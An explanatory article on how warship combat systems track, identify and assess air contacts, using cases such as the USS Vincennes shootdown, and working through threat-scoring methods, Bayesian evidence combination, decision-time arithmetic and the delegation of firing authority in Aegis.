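# Automated threat assessment and mistaken fire in naval combat

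## What happens between a radar echo and an order to fire?

A warship defends itself against aircraft and missiles with a combat system, the linked sensors, computers, displays and weapons that its crew uses to detect, identify and engage them. Anything the sensors pick up is called a contact, whether or not the crew has identified it. The crew follows contacts on consoles in a room inside the ship called the combat information center, where an officer decides whether to fire. Some of these decisions have been disastrously wrong. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people aboard, and in 2024 warships in the Red Sea fired on aircraft of their own side. Sailors fired on their own side long before there were computers, but automation has changed the evidence they rely on. The people in the room almost never see the aircraft, and a machine has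 already processed nearly everything they know about it.

Much of what the public knows about such rooms comes from the inquiry into the Vincennes shooting. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team, describes the displays, watch stations and standing orders of a cruiser with Aegis, the American combat system built around the SPY radar. The equipment has changed more since then than the order of the steps has. The steps are easiest to follow with an imaginary aircraft that takes off from a coastal airfield about forty nautical miles from a cruiser and turns towards it.

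### From echo to track

The radar transmits pulses and receives their echoes. A single echo gives a range, a bearing and, with the SPY radar, a height. After a few echoes, the computer can work out course and speed. It joins the echoes into a track, which is the running record of one contact, and gives the track a number. On Vincennes it did this within seconds of the first detection. Operators then refer to the contact by its track number and attach to that number whatever they learn or guess about the aircraft, so a mix-up of numbers can give one aircraft's identity to another.

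Stenzel and Posey's *Analyzing the German Frigate Hessen's Near-Miss of a U.S. Drone* credits the frigate's long-range radar with tracking up to 1,000 airborne targets at once, out to 400 kilometres. Nobody can study that many tracks, so the displays reduce them to symbols. On Vincennes, the captain and his senior officers looked at four flat screens, each 42 inches square. Each track's symbol had a line showing its speed and direction, and operators could add a tag of up to 24 characters. They could also draw coastlines and airways on the map beneath the symbols. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so to learn whether an aircraft was climbing or diving, someone had to compare successive readings on a smaller console display.

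The radar also did not identify the type of aircraft. In his endorsement of the inquiry, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out that Aegis had never been advertised as able to do so, and that the decision was still left to human judgment. At this stage, then, the system has only a number, a position and a motion for our aircraft.

### Finding out what it is

The quickest way to learn more is IFF, identification friend or foe. *Identification Equipment*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual, explains the mechanism. An interrogator on the ship transmits a coded radio query on 1,030 megahertz, in step with the radar. If the aircraft carries a working transponder, that device replies on 1,090 megahertz, and the reply shows up on the display beside the radar echo. The queries come in several modes:

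- Mode 1 returns a two-digit military code that indicates the aircraft's mission.
- Mode 2 returns a four-digit military code for the particular airframe.
- Mode 3/A, which military and civil aircraft share, returns the four-digit code that air traffic controllers use to follow a flight.
- Mode C returns the aircraft's pressure altitude in steps of 100 feet.
- Mode 4 sends an encrypted challenge, and its only purpose is to verify that the aircraft is friendly.
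- Mode 5, the military successor to Mode 4, encrypts both query and reply by newer methods.

The computer on Vincennes queried tracks at five miles and beyond once a minute, in modes 1, 2, 3/A and C. None of the four replies is strong evidence of an aircraft's identity. A pilot enters the codes for modes 1 and 3/A by hand and can change them. According to the US Department of Defense, Iranian military aircraft had replied in modes 1, 2 and 3/A, including with civil codes, and had at times flown along airline routes. Airliners sometimes changed codes while crossing the Gulf. An airliner would therefore be expected to reply with a civil code, but a fighter posing as an airliner might do so too.

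The training manual classes an aircraft that does not reply as "unknown" or "hostile", but IFF cannot establish that an aircraft is hostile. It can only confirm a friend, and a friend may fail to reply because its transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong cryptographic key. The aircraft's angle to the ship may also block the signal, which is why the Navy's newer airborne transponder uses two antennas instead of one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American doctrine for air defence, tells planners to set where friendly aircraft turn their IFF on and off, and to have a procedure for bringing home those that cannot identify themselves. It also warns that many small friendly drones carry no IFF and look similar or identical to the enemy's. Larger drones can also fail to reply. In February 2024, the crew of the frigate Hessen got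 no reply from one that turned out to be American.

The fault may also lie on the ship. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal year 2014 summary from the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes a joint exercise off the American east coast in June 2013. Aegis could not come online at the start of its part in the exercise because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. The Navy later corrected the manuals. Mode 5 also has a safeguard for friendly aircraft that have not replied, a final query just before weapons release called the "lethal interrogation". A transponder answers this query even if the pilot has left it in standby. The testers judged that Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile system both needed to improve before their crews could make full use of the safeguard.

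While the IFF queries go out, receivers on the ship search for signals from the aircraft's own radar. Some fighters' radars have a recognisable signal, and detecting one is good evidence that the aircraft is a fighter. The absence of a signal is poor evidence that the aircraft is harmless, because a pilot can attack with the radar off. In 1988, for example, Iran had over a thousand television-guided Maverick missiles, which require the pilot to keep the ship in sight but not to illuminate it with radar.

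Other ships and aircraft may have more information. They share tracks and their own positions over a radio network called a data link. Vincennes used Link 11, and many forces now use Link 16. If a friendly aircraft reports its position over the link and the report matches the track, that nearly settles the track's identity. This depends on both ends handling the same messages. In the 2013 exercise, some command systems had identified aircraft by Mode 5 but could not pass the result directly over Link 16, because the armed services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard.

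Last, the crew can compare the track with civil air routes and timetables. Matching a route tells them less where routes cover much of the sea. In 1988, eighteen commercial routes covered at least half of the Persian Gulf's navigable waters, so any aircraft there had a fair chance of being inside one. An aircraft that matches both route and schedule is probably an airliner, but one that is half an hour off schedule may be too, because flights can leave late.

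The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide all this evidence between two kinds of identification, positive and procedural. Positive identification relies on physical evidence, such as a sighting, an IFF reply, an emission or a known point of origin. Procedural identification relies on conduct. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed heights, headings and times counts as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nobody has positively identified it. Crews may also give the same identity to other aircraft flying in formation with one they have identified, which the Joint Chiefs call "guilt by association".

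### The label, and who assigns it

The outcome is an identity label, which appears as a symbol on every screen in the room. Names vary between navies and decades, but the usual set runs like this:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending ("unknown pending") | Nobody has evaluated the track yet |
| Unknown ("unknown evaluated") | Someone has evaluated it and the evidence does not settle the matter |
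| Friend | The evidence establishes that it belongs to the ship's own side |
| Assumed friend | Origin or conduct points to a friend, without proof |
| Neutral | It belongs to neither side, as most airliners do |
| Assumed enemy ("suspect") | Origin or conduct points to an enemy, without proof |
| Hostile | The crew has identified it as an enemy or judges that it is attacking |

The label on a radar track can reflect policy as well as observation. In 1988, American orders in the Gulf required crews to mark every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so an airliner and a fighter from the same runway began with the same symbol. General George Crist, the regional commander, had the order corrected afterwards. Computers could also assign labels. One rule in the Vincennes system changed an unknown track to an assumed enemy if it was at least thirty miles away, above 55,000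 feet and moving at 1,150 knots or more, which is higher and faster than ordinary airliners fly. The Joint Chiefs accept that automatic identification saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but they also list its errors, which include friendly fire, attacks on civilians and "inadvertent protection for the enemy".

Several people supply the information behind a track's label. On an Aegis cruiser like Vincennes, an identification supervisor works the IFF equipment and enters identities. Electronic warfare operators watch for radar emissions, and a tactical information coordinator maintains the shared picture of tracks. The anti-air warfare coordinator directs these operators, decides which tracks matter and prepares missiles for use against them. A missile system supervisor carries out the engagement. The tactical action officer ranks above the coordinator in this chain and directs the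 ship in combat on the captain's behalf. On Vincennes, the captain's standing orders allowed only him and the tactical action officer to release weapons. Both worked mostly from what others told them over headsets.

### Warning, ranking and firing

The aircraft in our example is still approaching, and the crew has classified it as assumed enemy. A crew member now calls it by radio, on 121.5 megahertz for civil aircraft and 243 megahertz for military ones. The caller usually doesn't know the aircraft's call sign and can only describe it. The US Department of Defense found that the standard warnings used in 1988 did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing, so a pilot could hear one and think it was meant for another aircraft.

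If an aircraft did not answer by radio, the orders of the time let the ship's crew lock a fire-control radar onto it, turn the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire, shoot flares, flash searchlights, train the guns and finally fire warning shots. The radar lock would alert a fighter pilot at once but not an airline pilot, because airliners do not normally carry radar warning equipment. Silence after a warning is therefore as ambiguous as silence after an IFF query, since an innocent aircrew unaware of the ship will respond to neither.

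Meanwhile the crew ranks the aircraft against everything else in the air. In this threat assessment, they judge how likely each contact is to attack, how soon and how dangerously. The computer alerts them to tracks that meet set conditions; on Vincennes, an inbound aircraft could set off one alert between 45 and 55 miles and another between 15 and 30. The coordinator assigns a weapon to a track near the top of the list, and the combat system works out the intercept. On Vincennes, the last step was for the captain to turn a key. Some systems can also fire without a separate human order for each target. At any point the crew can instead hold fire and keep tracking, querying and warning the aircraft as the range shrinks.

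### Three questions

The crew has to decide what an object is, what its operators intend, and whether the crew may fire. Accounts of mistaken fire often treat these three decisions as one. The third depends on the rules of engagement, a government's orders on when its forces may use weapons.

Identifying a contact does not establish what it intends to do or whether a ship may fire on it. An enemy patrol aircraft may be there only to observe, while an aircraft that seems harmless may be about to attack. According to the American orders for the Gulf, the most serious danger was a suicide attack by a craft that appeared to be operating normally until the last moment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that rules may also forbid firing at a target beyond visual range or across a border, and their doctrine separates the authority to label a contact from the authority to engage it.

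The rules also allow a crew to fire without identifying the target in some cases. In 1988 they required positive identification before anyone declared an aircraft hostile and engaged it, with a single exception for an aircraft that committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Current doctrine rests on the same idea, since commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their unit against either. The exception exists so that a crew does not have to wait to be attacked. The Gulf orders stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." A crew may therefore lawfully fire on a contact it has never identified because of what the contact appears to be doing. The decision then depends almost entirely on apparent intent, and the evidence for it may be no more than a closing course and unanswered radio calls.

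The crew can make two kinds of error. A false positive is judging an innocent or friendly object hostile, and a false negative is judging a real attacker harmless or missing it. These terms describe whether the judgment was correct, not whether anyone broke a rule. A captain can follow his orders and act reasonably on what he has heard, yet still shoot down an airliner or lose his ship by holding fire. More evidence would reduce both errors, but the aircraft keeps approaching while the crew collects it.

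## How does a combat system judge whether a contact is hostile?

A crew that has tracked, queried and called an approaching aircraft has several pieces of evidence, which may conflict. Engineers and officers make part of the decision about how much each piece counts long in advance, when they write the rules, scores or probability tables that the combat system applies to every track. Navies keep most details of their fielded rules secret, and the public record consists of research papers, prototypes and a few rules that inquiries have released. These sources are enough to show how the main methods work and what each one assumes.

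### If-then rules

An identification rule joins a set of conditions to a label. When a track meets all the conditions, the computer assigns the label or proposes it to an operator. The rule on Vincennes for high, fast contacts was of this kind. An invented set for a ship off a hostile coast might run as follows:

- A valid reply in Mode 4 or Mode 5 makes the track a friend.
- An origin in the hostile country makes it an assumed enemy.
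- A civil code, a position inside an airway, a height above 20,000 feet and a speed below 550 knots together make it neutral.
- No IFF reply, a height below 5,000 feet and a range under 20 miles together make it an assumed enemy and alert the anti-air warfare coordinator.

An airliner from the hostile country meets the origin rule as soon as it takes off, so the system labels it an assumed enemy. Some minutes later, when it has climbed, it also meets the airliner rule, which would label it neutral. The crew has to choose which rule takes precedence. The origin rule would keep every airliner from that country labelled an assumed enemy, but the airliner rule would let a fighter get a neutral label by flying like an airliner.

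Rules are easy to check, because an operator can see which conditions a track met. But they use sharp thresholds, and the label does not show how narrowly a track qualified. On Vincennes, an unknown track that was distant and fast enough would have stayed unknown at 54,900 feet and become an assumed enemy at 55,100. Rules work well only if their writers foresaw the situations that arise and the sensor readings are right. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (Das, 2019) simulates a land-based air defence in which an aircraft that answers IFF with the wrong code becomes a "suspect". That rule would also label a friendly aircraft a suspect if it had the wrong codes loaded.

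A points system lets a strong sign of civil traffic offset a weak sign of attack. A Naval Postgraduate School thesis by Ozkan describes an earlier simulation of an Aegis cruiser's combat information center that used one. The simulation gave each cue, or piece of evidence about the contact, a weight. It then added up the weights and compared the total with a threshold for each category of contact. Air-defence staff at a training detachment in San Diego helped to set the weights and thresholds. However, the total is only right if each cue should count for the same number of points whatever the other cues are.

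### Scores from motion alone

Identification rules are meant to establish what a contact is, while a kinematic threat score uses the contact's position and velocity from radar to measure only how near it will come and how soon. The score often includes the closest point of approach, the distance at which the contact will pass the ship if both hold their course and speed.

Let **r** be the contact's position relative to the ship and **v** its velocity relative to the ship. After a time t the contact will be at **r** + **v**t. Its distance from the ship is smallest at

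t(CPA) = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

and the distance at that moment is

d(CPA) = |**r** + **v** t(CPA)|

The dot means that one multiplies the two east-west components, multiplies the two north-south components, and adds the results. A negative time means that the contact has already passed its closest point. The time to arrival is the range divided by the speed at which the range is shrinking:

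t(arrival) = |**r**| / c, where c = −(**r** · **v**) / |**r**|

Suppose an aircraft is 3 miles east and 30 miles north of the ship and moves due south relative to it at 360 knots, or 6 miles a minute. Then **r** · **v** is −180 and **v** · **v** is 36, so the aircraft will be closest in five minutes, 3 miles away. Its time to arrival is also about five minutes. The predicted passing distance is sensitive to heading, and a ten-degree turn would change it to about 8 miles, or to about 2 miles on the other side of the ship, depending on the direction of the turn.

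A formula then converts these quantities into a score. Lee and Park (2023), in *Threat-Based Resource Allocation Strategy for Target Tracking in a Cognitive Radar Network*, define threat as a number between 0 and 1 that falls as distance grows. In their worked case it falls along a straight line. If the line runs from 1 at the ship to 0 at 40 miles, a contact at 30 miles scores 0.25 and one at 10 miles scores 0.75. A score that uses both passing distance and time could take this form:

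threat = (1 − d(CPA)/20) × (1 − t(arrival)/15)

Distances are in miles and times in minutes, and the score is zero if either bracketed term is negative. The aircraft in the example scores about 0.56. The limits of 20 miles and 15 minutes are arbitrary, and a ship's officers would set them to suit its weapons and the waters it operates in.

Lee and Park wanted a threat score to help decide how much time each radar in a network should spend on a single target. The straight line suits that purpose because it lets them calculate how much an error in measured position changes the score. With the 40-mile line, a range error of two miles shifts the score by 0.05. In their scenario the target is a missile flying at something like a command post, so its identity is not in doubt.

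Over a busy sea, the main difficulty is identifying the contact, and its motion alone is not enough to do that. An airliner and a fighter on the same course at the same speed get the same score. The calculation also assumes that the contact will not turn and that it has to reach the ship to do harm, but an aircraft with missiles can attack from a distance. The time until it reaches firing range would be a better measure, but calculating that requires knowing the type of aircraft and its weapons.

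### Fuzzy labels and weighted criteria

Some researchers combine motion with other evidence using fuzzy logic, which lets a contact belong partly to more than one category. A contact at 12 miles might be "close" to degree 0.7 and "medium" to degree 0.3. Das uses six inputs: range, speed, height, angle of approach, type of target and intent. One rule assigns high threat to a very lethal target that is close, fast, low and approaching at a high angle with the intention to strike. The computer multiplies the degrees to find how strongly each rule applies, then takes a weighted average of the results. The inputs allow 1,215 rules, but Das writes only a small number, based on intuition and expert opinion, tunes them in simulation, and has the computer interpolate the rest.

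The method removes the jump at 55,000 feet, but it needs intent as an input, which is what the crew is trying to find out. In Das's model, intent values depend on a "conflict level" that the user sets between 0 for peacetime and 1 for full-scale war. A flight's threat value can therefore change because someone has revised an opinion about the political situation. That opinion is relevant, but the user cannot tell from the final number how much of it came from the aircraft and how much from the conflict level.

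Multi-criteria scoring makes the weight of each criterion explicit. In *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Sahni and Das, 2026), experts compare criteria two at a time, such as height and speed, and judge which matters more and by how much. A computer derives weights from these comparisons and ranks each target by its distance from an imaginary best case and worst case. A ballistic missile ranked first of nine targets, with a score of 0.617. The next five scored between 0.379 and 0.406, a very narrow range on which to base an order. A single fighter on a close, fast, low strike ranked eighth, behind an "other" aircraft on surveillance, even though the study's own fuzzy rules rate the fighter's threat high and the surveillance aircraft's low. The method ranks targets even when their scores barely differ, and it was run only in simulation. *Threat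 assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks* (Taşdemir and Atan, 2026) adds a step that fills in missing data and a network that learns from examples.

### How experienced crews weigh the cues

Most of these weights come from asking experts, so the way experts judge affects the system's assessments. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises studies with US Navy personnel who had on average three and a half years at sea in air-defence posts on Aegis ships. The researchers identified 18 cues, and a participant typically used between 6 and 13 of them to assess an aircraft.

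Liebhaber and Feher weighted each cue by how often and how early participants used it. The six cues with the most weight, in order, were the aircraft's origin, its IFF mode, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to an airway, and radar emissions. Speed, range, course and closest point of approach ranked lower. A score based only on passing distance and time to arrival therefore leaves out the six cues that these experienced participants relied on most.

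The participants seemed to begin by guessing the type of aircraft. For each type they had a set of expectations, which Liebhaber and Feher call a template. It contained the cues that matter for that type, a normal range for each, and a baseline threat rating. The templates for airliners and military jets, for instance, shared some cues but not others. Participants then compared the aircraft with the template, and the better it fitted, the lower they rated the threat. The researchers inferred the templates from the participants' answers and did not study how people form or choose between them.

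Each cue also moved the threat rating up or down on a scale from 1 to 7. For an aircraft over coastal waters, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 and 500 knots added 1.8. Jet airliners cruise at a little under 500 knots, so a large adjustment for speed can raise the rating of ordinary traffic.

Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that participants dropped their template when the data contradicted it. Participants fitted the unexpected data into the picture they already had, so a wrong first guess can survive a good deal of contrary evidence. In about 36 percent of the cases with unexpected data, they explained it by citing either another cause for the reading or an intention that would account for it. One unexpected value among the six most heavily weighted cues could change the rating, and participants responded to such single cues more than to the overall pattern.

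The threat rating did not depend on how many cues a participant examined, so participants were not simply adding up points. This result is hard to reconcile with an earlier study by Liebhaber and a colleague, which, as Ozkan summarises it, found that people looked at more factors when a track was more threatening.

Liebhaber and Feher turned their results into an algorithm that checks the six most heavily weighted cues first and goes on to the others only if one of the six is outside its expected range. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.708 with those of 17 experienced participants, so it accounted for about half of the variation in theirs. Like them, it rated enemy tracks higher than friendly ones. But agreement with experts is a limited test, because an algorithm modelled on their habits will also reproduce their mistakes. When the researchers consulted air-defence officers about a display,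 the officers asked for "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a number, because they felt that a number implied more precision than the judgment had.

### Combining probabilities

Probability theory offers a way to weigh a cue that does not depend on how alarming it looks. The weight is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the cue if the contact is an attacker divided by the probability of seeing it if the contact is innocent. A ratio above 1 makes an attack more likely and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. Something that attackers and airliners do equally often has a ratio of 1 and is worth nothing as evidence, however menacing it feels. Bayes' theorem then gives the updated odds:

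odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio for cue 1 × ratio for cue 2 × …

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, the share of such contacts that are hostile. The multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent within each group. Among airliners, for example, knowing that an aircraft shows one cue must not change the chance that it shows another.

NATO has standardised a version of this calculation under the number STANAG 4162. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009) has since given way to a newer edition, but its approach is public in outline. Bodenmüller, in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (2018), an engineer's account from Airbus, explains the steps and reports that airborne, naval and ground-based systems already use them:

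1. The computer attaches a sensor's report to a track and reduces it to a declaration, such as "civil code received".
2. A table for that sensor gives the probability of the declaration for each thing the sensor can tell apart. The list of probabilities is a likelihood vector.
3. Sensors tell different things apart, so a second table converts each vector to a common set of classes. A typical set divides contacts into own, enemy and non-aligned, and each of those into civil and military.
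4. The computer compares the sensors in pairs and alerts the operator if one makes a class very likely and another makes it very unlikely.
5. It multiplies the vectors together, class by class, and then by the "Force Mix Ratio", the share of each class that planners expect in the area. After rescaling, the results are the probabilities of the classes.
6. A loss table states how bad it would be to give each label to each class of contact. The computer recommends the label with the lowest expected loss.

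The conversion to common classes is a short sum. If D is the declaration, O a state that the sensor can detect and B a class of contact, then

p(D|B) = sum over all O of p(D|O) × p(O|B)

Suppose the equipment registers a civil code nine times in ten when an aircraft sends one and never when it does not. Suppose also that every airliner sends a civil code and three attackers in ten send one as a disguise. The probability of registering a civil code is then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for an airliner and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for an attacker. The likelihood ratio is 0.27/0.9 = 0.3, so a registered civil code reduces the odds of an attack to 30% of their previous value but does not bring them near zero.

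Because of the loss table, the computer may not recommend the most probable label. If the loss for calling an enemy neutral is high enough, the computer will recommend "suspect" for a contact that is probably an airliner. Bodenmüller adds that a system needs different loss tables for different circumstances, such as when the alert state rises from peace to tension or a contact enters the ship's safety zone. A label can therefore change without any new information about the aircraft's identity. Bodenmüller prints the tables with letters in place of values, so the losses that a navy actually assigns remain unknown.

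An operator who sees only the label cannot tell any of this. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* describes a prototype that Stroscher and Schneider built on a draft of the NATO standard. The prototype gives an explanation with its recommendation.

An alternative approach, evidential reasoning, can leave part of the belief uncommitted when the evidence cannot separate two possibilities. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 2013) describes its use in Horizon, a prototype for a submarine's sonar team. Horizon discounts each report by 0, 20 or 40 percent, depending on the reliability of its source. This is partly to avoid zeros, because a single mistaken zero in a multiplication rules out a possibility regardless of later evidence. However, weak evidence, once discounted, may lead to no conclusion. Neither approach has replaced the other, and a testbed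 at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, described in Peri's *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, uses both.

### Counting the same fact twice

Suppose an aircraft leaves a joint civil and military airfield, approaches the ship, sends a civil code and does not answer radio calls, as the airliner that Vincennes shot down did. Suppose also that the ship is under the air route from that airfield, and that 1,000 civil aircraft cross the area for every 10 attackers. These figures and those in the table are invented, except the ratio for the civil code, which comes from the calculation above.

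| Cue | Probability if an attacker | Probability if a civil aircraft | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the joint airfield | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Closes the ship | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6 |
| Sends a civil code | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| Does not answer the radio | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 |

If the cues were independent, they would multiply the odds by 8 × 6 × 0.3 × 2 = 28.8. The odds would rise from 0.01 (10 to 1,000) to 0.288, which is a 22 percent probability that the aircraft is attacking.

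But the airfield and the closing course are not independent. Every scheduled flight on the route leaves that airfield and flies towards the ship, because the ship is under the route. Of the 1,000 civil aircraft, 100 leave the airfield and all 100 fly towards the ship. The calculation that assumed independence predicted only 15 (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.15). Among attackers, the proportion that does both is still 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, so the two cues together have a ratio of 0.72/0.10 = 7.2 instead of 48. With the civil code and the silence included, the evidence multiplies the odds by 4.3, and the probability of an attack is about 4 percent.

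One can also compare an attacker directly with a scheduled flight on the route. Every scheduled flight shows both the airfield and course cues, so their combined ratio is 0.72/1, which slightly favours the airliner. The combined ratio for all four cues is 0.43. With starting odds of 10 attackers to 100 scheduled flights, the probability that the contact is an attacker is again about 4 percent.

The worst mistake is to mix the two comparisons and so count part of the evidence twice. A crew might start with odds of 10 to 100 because it is already considering only aircraft on that route, and then treat the airfield and the course as new evidence. Multiplying 0.1 by 28.8 gives odds of 2.88, or a probability of 74 percent, even though the evidence is the same as before.

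Radio silence can lead to a similar error. A pilot who is not listening on the ship's chosen frequency will miss every call, so repeated calls add little evidence unless the ship changes the frequency or the wording. If one unanswered call has a ratio of 2, treating four as having a ratio of 16 would overstate the evidence. Silence may also be linked to the civil code, because an attacker posing as an airliner has a reason to answer the radio and keep up the disguise. If such attackers stay silent no more often than airliners do, silence has a ratio of 1 and the probability that the contact is hostile falls to about 2 percent.

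Dependence between cues can also cause a system to miss an attack. Airliners often descend and often accelerate, but they seldom accelerate in a steep descent toward a ship. If 20 percent of civil aircraft show each cue but only 1 percent show both, multiplying the separate figures gives 4 percent, four times the true rate.

NATO's standard has a chapter on "Fusion options regarding dependencies", so its drafters knew of the problem. In Horizon, Mansell leaves much of it to the operator, who has to recognise, for example, that two intelligence reports quoting one source are not independent. That is harder when the evidence arrives over a data link because, as Bodenmüller points out, links such as Link 16 pass on the final identification without its basis. A ship that receives "assumed enemy" from another ship may take it as a second opinion when both crews have relied on the same airfield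 as evidence. He would prefer ships to exchange the likelihood vectors, which show what kind of evidence each ship used.

A complete solution would be a table with a probability for every combination of cues, which for ten yes-or-no cues means 1,024 combinations. Records of ordinary traffic could supply the probabilities for airliners, but attacks on warships are too rare to supply them for attackers, so designers have to rely on intelligence and judgment for those.

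## How much time does a crew have, and what does it hand to the machine?

A computer can apply a rule or multiply a few probabilities in a fraction of a second, but the crew needs longer to collect evidence, pass it on over headsets and decide. How long they can take depends mainly on how far away the contact is when the ship's radar first detects it. For a missile flying just above the waves, the curvature of the earth limits that distance.

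### From the horizon to the last moment to fire

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar cannot normally detect anything below the horizon. Take an antenna at height h above an earth of radius R. The line from the antenna that just touches the sea, the earth's radius at that point and the line from the antenna to the earth's centre form a right-angled triangle. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the distance d to the horizon:

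d² = (R + h)² − R² ≈ 2Rh

The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards. Engineers usually allow for this by using four-thirds of the earth's true radius, or about 8,495 kilometres. With d in kilometres and h in metres, the formula becomes d ≈ 4.12√h. The missile is also above the sea and has a horizon distance of its own, so the radar can reach it at the sum of the two:

horizon range ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

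An antenna 16 metres up and a missile 4 metres up give 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 kilometres.

The crew cannot spend the missile's whole approach deciding, because the ship's own interceptor missile needs time to launch and fly out. Let D be the horizon range, v the attacking missile's speed, u the interceptor's average speed, m the closest distance at which the crew will accept an interception, and s the time the system needs to form a track and launch. Then

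time to decide = (D − m)/v − m/u − s

Suppose the interceptor averages 800 metres per second, it must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, and tracking and launch together take 15 seconds. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular ship. A missile at 280 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, takes 70.4 seconds to fly from the horizon to the interception point. Subtracting 6.3 seconds for the interceptor's flight and 15 for tracking and launch leaves the crew about 49 seconds. A supersonic missile at 800 metres per second covers the same distance in 24.7 seconds, which leaves them about 3 seconds.

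Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

| Assumption changed | Time to decide, missile at 280 m/s | Time to decide, missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 s | 3 s |
| Antenna at 30 metres instead of 16 | 71 s | 11 s |
| Interception allowed as close as 2 kilometres | 64 s | 11 s |
| Radar first detects the missile at 20 kilometres | 32 s | None |
| Crew wants time to check the first shot for 5 seconds and fire again | 34 s | None |

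A ship may detect a small missile late because the missile can be hard to pick out among radar echoes from the waves. Detection can also come earlier than usual, when a layer of humid air over a warm sea traps radar waves and carries them past the horizon. To have time for a second shot at the supersonic missile, the ship would have to launch its first interceptor when the missile was 28 kilometres away and still below the horizon. A crew facing such a missile may therefore fire two interceptors at once, which leaves no pause between shots to reconsider.

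Few of the identification steps described earlier fit into 49 seconds. Even the computer's next routine IFF query may come too late. An operator can query a track sooner, but the crew has no time to call on two radio frequencies, wait for an answer and look through airline timetables. A patrol aircraft can give the crew much more time. At 3,000 metres, its radar horizon for the same low missile is about 234 kilometres, which the slower missile takes 14 minutes to cover.

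A crew with 3 seconds to decide has little doubt that the object is a weapon, because no airliner flies at 800 metres per second a few metres above the sea. An object flying at 280 metres per second (544 knots) gives the crew more time but is harder to identify, because a fighter can easily reach that speed.

For an aircraft at height, the horizon hardly limits the crew's time. The deadline depends on what the aircraft might be carrying, and the longer the range of the weapon the crew suspects, the less time it has to discover that it is wrong. The aircraft in the earlier example leaves an airfield 40 nautical miles away and closes at 360 knots. By the formula, the crew has nearly six minutes if it needs only to stop the aircraft 5 kilometres from the ship, but about two minutes and twenty seconds if it suspects a weapon that the pilot could release from 20 nautical miles.

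### What crews in the Red Sea reported

From late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, fired drones and missiles at merchant ships and warships in the Red Sea. Jon Gambrell of the Associated Press, who reported from the American warships there in June 2024, wrote that crews sometimes had only seconds to confirm a launch, confer with other ships and open fire. CNN reported that in January 2024 a cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. A missile flying at 280 metres per second covers a mile in just under six seconds.

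These reports fit the lower end of the illustrative range, but they are not measurements. The count of seconds may start at the launch, at the first radar detection or when an operator reports the track, and those moments can be far apart. Reporters also hear most about the closest calls. Many of the Houthi weapons were slow propeller drones. By the formula, a drone flying at 50 metres per second at the same low height would leave a crew about six minutes. The ballistic missiles were much faster, but they climb high above the horizon, where a radar can detect them early.

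### Four degrees of delegation

When a crew has too little time to handle every step, it can let the combat system carry out more of them. These arrangements differ in what a person must do before a weapon fires, and therefore in what happens if nobody acts.

| Arrangement | Work of the combat system | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual firing | It tracks contacts; operators choose the target and order each step | No shot |
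| Firing on approval | It proposes a target, assigns a weapon and works out the intercept | No shot |
| Firing unless an officer vetoes it | It does all of that and then fires | A shot |
| Fully automatic firing | It fires on anything within preset limits, without waiting for anyone | A shot |

Suppose an officer has 3 seconds and reaches a sound judgment that quickly in only two cases out of ten. If the ship needs the officer's approval to fire, it will fail to fire at eight of every ten real attackers. If it fires unless the officer objects, it will shoot at eight of every ten friendly contacts that the computer has wrongly selected. The officer is no faster or slower in one case than in the other. Moving from approval to veto turns the same delay from a cause of false negatives into a cause of false positives. (Whether an officer who does have time will catch the computer's errors is a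 separate question, which bears on the value of human approval as a safeguard.)

A veto also becomes more like fully automatic firing as the time available shrinks. An officer with 49 seconds can look at a track and cancel the shot. An officer with 3 seconds still has a cancel button but may barely have time to read the alert.

### The settings in Aegis and Phalanx

Aegis crews delegate through doctrine statements, which are if-then rules like the identification rules described earlier, except that they can lead to a launch as well as a label. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the American policy on autonomous weapons, describes four modes in *Army of None* (2018). In manual, people direct the whole engagement. In semi-auto, the computer works out the firing solution and a person takes over from there. Auto SM automates more of the steps, but a person must still act before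 the missile launches. Auto-special is the only mode in which the system fires by itself at tracks that meet the conditions, leaving the crew to stop it if necessary. In every mode, the crew can block all firing with a key switch.

P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) lists a different set of four modes: semi-automatic, automatic special, automatic, and casualty. In casualty mode, the system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit. In Singer's version of automatic special, people set the priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. The two lists may describe different versions of the software, or one may be mistaken. The Navy does not publish the details. Both lists include a way for a crew to set Aegis to launch without a separate human order for each target.

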